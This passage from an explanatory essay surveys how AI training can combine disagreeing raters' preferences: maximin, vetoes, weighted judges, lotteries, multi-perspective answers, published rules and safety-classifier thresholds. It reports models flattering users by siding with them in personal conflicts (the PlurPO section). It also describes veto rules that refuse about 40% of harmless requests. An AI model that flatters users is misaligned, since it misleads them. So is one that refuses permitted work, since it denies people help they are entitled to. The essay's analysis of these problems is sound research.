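Averaging favours A and maximin favours C. But maximin compares groups by their average over everything the policy writes, so a policy that gave A to half the owners and B to the other half would do as well as one that always gave C.

Maximin also needs scores that are comparable between groups, but preference pairs determine only the gaps between scores within each group. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves those gaps unchanged but can change which group counts as the worst off, so someone has to set each group's zero point by convention.

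Small groups, often the ones the maximin rule is meant to protect, benefit least from it. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment on film reviews in which most of the population prefers positive reviews and a minority prefers concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before maximin training brought it close to parity. Below that, its reward model had too few labels to learn from, so the policy was trained on a poor estimate of what the group wanted. Their method has all groups share a layer that learns common traits, and gives each group only its own weights on those traits. This improved win rates by up to 20% over the original method. The benefit depends on the groups having something in common, and other people's labels help least with learning a group's most distinctive views.

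### When one objection is enough

In the extreme, protecting the worst-off rater gives every rater a veto. Suppose a policy refuses whenever any of ten raters would object, and each rater independently objects to 5% of harmless requests. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the policy refuses about 40% of harmless requests, although each rater would allow 95% of them.

The refusal rate depends on how much the raters' objections overlap. If all ten raters object to the same requests, the policy refuses only 5%, and if no two object to the same one, it refuses 50%. A varied panel will usually have less overlap, so a veto leads to the most refusals with the kind of panel that best represents different views.

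A veto can still be useful when the panel is small and its task is narrow. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PlurPO, which uses a veto to stop models from siding with users in personal conflicts. Given a user's account of a conflict, a frozen copy of the model lists people the advice would affect and picks the three most relevant. For a researcher who asked whether to let AI write their conference reviews, it picked the papers' authors, the conference's area chair and the researcher's partner. The model then writes ten candidate responses, and the frozen copy judges whether each one endorses the user's action or pushes back. The frozen copy also simulates the three people and the user, each of whom accepts or vetoes that stance. Each training pair consists of a preferred response that all four accept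 and a rejected response that at least one of them vetoes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained four models of about 8 to 14 billion parameters this way. On general requests for advice, the average gap between how often the models and human advisers endorsed the user fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. The models endorsed stated plans to cause harm 3.4% of the time, down from 34.4%. When Reddit readers had judged that the user was in the wrong, the models sided with the user 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. On Qwen3-8B, the main model they reported, PlurPO did better overall than several prompts, including one that just added "Be critical."

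GPT-5-mini, an LLM judge, classified all of these responses. The first two figures count only responses that clearly endorsed or criticised the user. On the harmful plans, Qwen3-8B took such a position in only 16% of its responses before training and in 86% afterwards, so the two endorsement rates cover very different shares of its responses. The veto also had a drawback, because the trained model more often condemned users in the Reddit conflicts whom readers had cleared.

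PlurPO's success is weak evidence about contested cases, because the simulated people judge only whether a response endorses the user or pushes back. If the user vetoes all criticism and somebody else vetoes all endorsement, no response passes, and the method has no preferred response to build a pair from. It therefore learns mainly from conflicts where the simulated people can agree. A single model also simulates what an area chair or a partner would think, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may reflect stereotypes.

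### Fixing the weights before scoring

A weighted average can be less extreme than a veto, which gives each person all or nothing. But an LLM judge that gives one overall score also sets the weights, and it may set them differently each time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, showed this for group travel plans, where one itinerary has to suit travellers with conflicting needs. They rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept all the facts, and had three LLM judges score every version. For plans of medium or high quality, the average variance in scores between versions rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. In one case, discussing the travellers in a different order moved a plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

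Their method, DecompR, sets each traveller's weight before it receives any plan, with higher weights for travellers whose needs are harder to meet, and then estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately. In their example, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights give an average of 0.72. If the first traveller's needs are the hardest to meet and get a weight of 0.67, the average drops to 0.55, and the policy gains more from improving the plan for that person.

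Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with DecompR and with three other kinds of judge, then tested it on 650 new tasks.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Rubric | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |

All four rewards made the plans more useful to the group, but only DecompR's also made them fairer. The comparison can't show how much of that difference came from the choice of weights, because DecompR also checks facts such as prices with software where it can, and nobody trained a policy on the same separate estimates with equal weights. In the consistency tests, equal weights were about as stable as DecompR's.

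Choosing the weights is a moral decision. Giving more weight to people with demanding needs helps a traveller who can't walk far, but it also rewards anyone who exaggerates their needs. DecompR at least lets other people inspect the weights before the policy generates any text.

### Proportions and lotteries

The rules so far combine several people's views into one reward, but a developer who has trained a set of rewards can also keep them separate. Halpern and colleagues explain that the system could then show the user several outputs, combine them into a consensus statement, choose the policy closest to the user's stated preference, or pick one of the policies at random.

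The policy can choose among answers at random, giving each one as often as a chosen population would. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model that matches a population in this way distributionally pluralistic. Ordinary training works against this, because the policy can end up giving the majority's answer nearly every time, even when the majority is modest.

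*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that needs only pairwise votes. For each response, the rule finds the lowest share of votes that response won in any comparison. That share is an upper limit on the proportion of people who rank the response first, since those people would vote for it every time. The policy then gives each response with probability proportional to its limit.

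In the three-colour example, red's worst result was 40% against blue, blue's was 60% against both others, and green's was 0% against red. The rule therefore gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which are the shares of people who put each one first.

| Rule | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score from pooled labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional rule | 40% | 60% | 0% |

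The match isn't always exact, because pairwise votes don't fully determine first choices. If half the raters rank three responses x, y, z and the other half rank them z, y, x, the rule gives y a third of the answers, although nobody ranked it first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the maximal lottery shown in the table. It sets probabilities so that no other set of probabilities would beat them in a vote, on average. Often one response beats each of the others in a majority vote. The lottery then gives that response every time, however narrow the wins, and never gives one that only a minority prefers. It spreads its choices only when there is no such winner. In a three-way cycle with equal margins, each colour gets a third.

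Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always choose the majority's winner and also guarantee every group some share of the answers. They propose a setting that shifts the balance between these two aims, and they test it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the proportional end, the chosen film beat a random one 60% of the time, and every film got at least 49% of its fair share. At the majority end, the win rate rose to 78%, but some films that people had ranked first were never chosen. When they fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on general instructions, the differences from ordinary preference training were much smaller. In that test, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers, which probably added noise.

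Matching a population is useful when a model has to simulate one, for example to test a survey before giving it to real people. It is harder to justify for an assistant. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the assistant would also express harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that it is unclear which population a general assistant should match.

A model can also match a population's overall preferences exactly while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one of which chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two rates still predicts 50% for the whole population. A developer could instead combine separate models of each community, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportion to their numbers. But *Distributional Alignment of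 LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that this relies on each model representing its community well, which is hard to test.

### Several views in one answer

The policy may not have to choose a side if its answer can be long enough. Sorensen and colleagues call a response Overton-pluralistic if it covers all the reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.

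Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to answer this way without a special prompt. Their data pairs everyday moral situations with at least five perspectives each, which a language model wrote and people later reviewed. The policy lists perspectives, then summarises them for the user. The main reward is the share of reference perspectives it covers, measured by a small model that compares sentences. Each listed perspective can match only one reference, so the policy can't get credit twice for one idea. A second reward, with a fifth of the weight, encourages the policy to list perspectives that differ from each other. Without it, the policy learned to raise its coverage by writing longer and longer answers.

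The table compares the trained models with models explicitly instructed to give several perspectives. The first test uses new situations from the same collection and automatic language inference to score how well an answer covers the references. The second uses questions about politics and society from another source, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the answers.

| Model | Same collection | Other questions |
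|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, a system of several models | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training greatly improved the small model, and part of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar questions, but GPT-5.4 still did better on those with only a prompt. The trained model's lead on the first test probably comes partly from learning how this collection words its perspectives. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may also favour the values of majority groups, which would limit what the policy can learn from it about real disagreement.

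Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a poor decision can present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that language models are bad at this. Wu and Bodhwani found only four papers that tested this kind of pluralism against people's actual views, and none that did so for separate countries or social groups.

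An answer with several views works best when the user wants to understand a question. The owner in the pet prompt asked for a list of methods, which the policy must either provide or omit. Even if the policy explains both opinions about physical discipline, omitting the list would leave out what two raters wanted, and including it would offend the other three.

### Adapting to the user

The policy could instead give different answers to different people. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if it can faithfully reflect a chosen perspective or value on request. A user who likes short answers could then get them without shortening everyone else's. Differences over length and layout account for much of the disagreement in preference data, so this could settle a large share of it with few drawbacks.

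If the user does not state a preference, the system may have to infer it. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) aims to learn individual reward functions from conflicting labels without knowing who gave them. A system that infers a person's preferences from their group is likely to stereotype them. Even accurate personalisation serves only the user, and Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate goal from representing disagreement in a population.

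Adapting to the user is a poor answer when others bear the consequences. If the policy gives the list of methods to owners who approve of physical discipline, it will satisfy them but won't address the three raters' worry about the animals. The models that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set out to correct similarly adapted to the person telling the story and ignored the others in it. A developer therefore has to decide which perspectives users may choose, which is much the same as deciding which views are reasonable.

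### Asking a question

If raters disagree because a prompt is unclear, the policy can ask the user what they meant. Suppose that a prompt has two equally likely readings, and that an answer is worth 5 points to the user if it fits the intended reading and 1 point if it doesn't. Guessing is worth 3 points on average. Asking first is worth 5 points minus the nuisance of an extra message, so it is better if the nuisance costs less than 2. If one reading is 90% likely, guessing is worth 4.6 and the policy should ask only if the nuisance costs less than 0.4. (A single response that covers both readings may beat either option.)

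A critic that keeps the disagreement can help identify such prompts, but the reward must also account for the value of asking clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues tested an LLM judge that marked down these questions, and a policy trained against it would learn not to ask them.

The policy can ask the user for missing facts, such as a patient's age or the kind of server they want. More facts can't settle what counts as cruelty to a dog, because the five raters could know everything about the owner and the animal and still disagree.

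### Sending the case to a person

A developer can also refer difficult cases to experts. Lail would send experts the items on which the judge lacks information, since more labels won't settle a dispute. In the experiment with weighted dice, seeing more rolls reduced uncertainty about a die's odds from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimated randomness of the rolls stayed between 0.85 and 0.87.

This is good advice for a developer buying labels, but it doesn't cover cases that need a decision. If psychiatrists would disagree about a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, asking another psychiatrist won't end the disagreement, but a clinician who takes responsibility for the user can still decide what happens next. The outcome may then depend on who is on duty. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had different standards, so users would have received different treatment depending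 on which of them handled the case. Referring a case to a person also takes time, so it suits an appeal over a removed post better than a conversation in which someone needs an immediate reply.

### Settling the case by a published rule

Many developers would object to holding a new vote on every response. They can instead write down how the model should treat contested cases, publish the document and train the model to follow it. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, and Anthropic with a constitution for its Claude models. A rubric sets out such rules for a single task. All of these extend the prescriptive approach from rating to the model's own behaviour.

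The case for such rules is strong. Two owners who ask the pet question on the same day should get the same treatment, but a proportional policy could treat them differently. Outsiders can read a rule, predict what the model will do and complain if it does something else. They can also object to the rule itself, whereas few people could find out that a model declines a request because three of five contractors once preferred that. A rule can also use any of the other methods, such as requiring several views on political questions and a single firm answer on medical emergencies.

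But somebody has to write the rule, and dissenters may lose every case it covers instead of only some. Public consultation can help. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave in contested cases and had compared their views with the Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others, so the public had some influence but the company kept the final decision. A sample of that size is also too small to reveal much about the views of most minorities within it.

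Written rules still need interpretation. In *Judging the Judges*, five LLM judges applied the same medical rubrics, and the policies trained with those judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench. That range is about half the improvement that training with the best judge made over the starting model. On the science questions, two judges using the same rubric gave scores that differed by more than 40% of the scale for about a quarter of the answers. A rule may also leave out a whole kind of problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that AI constitutions have tended to focus on safety and have not been enough to stop models from flattering users.

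A critic that keeps the disagreement among raters can help with both faults. If raters applying a rule split on a case, the people who wrote it can check whether its wording is unclear. They can also learn who objects to the rule, and how often, when raters giving their own opinions oppose it. They may still keep the rule, but they would do so knowing about the objections, which answers much of the complaint that nobody openly chose how to resolve the disagreement.

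### One threshold for everyone

The same choices arise when a critic checks finished responses instead of training the policy. A safety classifier usually blocks any response whose score passes a threshold, and the threshold is the same for every user. So if a nurse and a teenager ask the same question about lethal doses, either both will see the answer or neither will.

A per-rater critic lets the developer set the threshold as a number of objections. The ten raters from the earlier example each object to 5% of harmless requests. Suppose each also recognises 20% of dangerous ones, perhaps because the danger lies in a coded phrase that few people know. If their objections are independent, the results are as follows.

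| Objections needed to block | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 89% |
| 2 | 9% | 62% |
| 3 | 1% | 32% |

Requiring a second objection makes the system much less annoying, but it raises the share of dangerous requests that get through from 11% to 38%. No threshold does well on both, because counting objections gives the same weight to a rater who knows the phrase and a rater who has misread the request. A developer who knows which raters recognise coded insults could let any one of them block a post on that subject, and require several objections for everything else.

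The developer could also block requests that draw three objections and send those with one or two to a person. But 39% of harmless requests would go to human reviewers, far too many for a popular product. Asking the policy to try again is cheaper, but it gives dangerous responses more chances to get through. The critic catches a dangerous response 89% of the time on a single attempt, but if its errors vary independently from one attempt to the next, there is a 29% chance that at least one gets through over three attempts.
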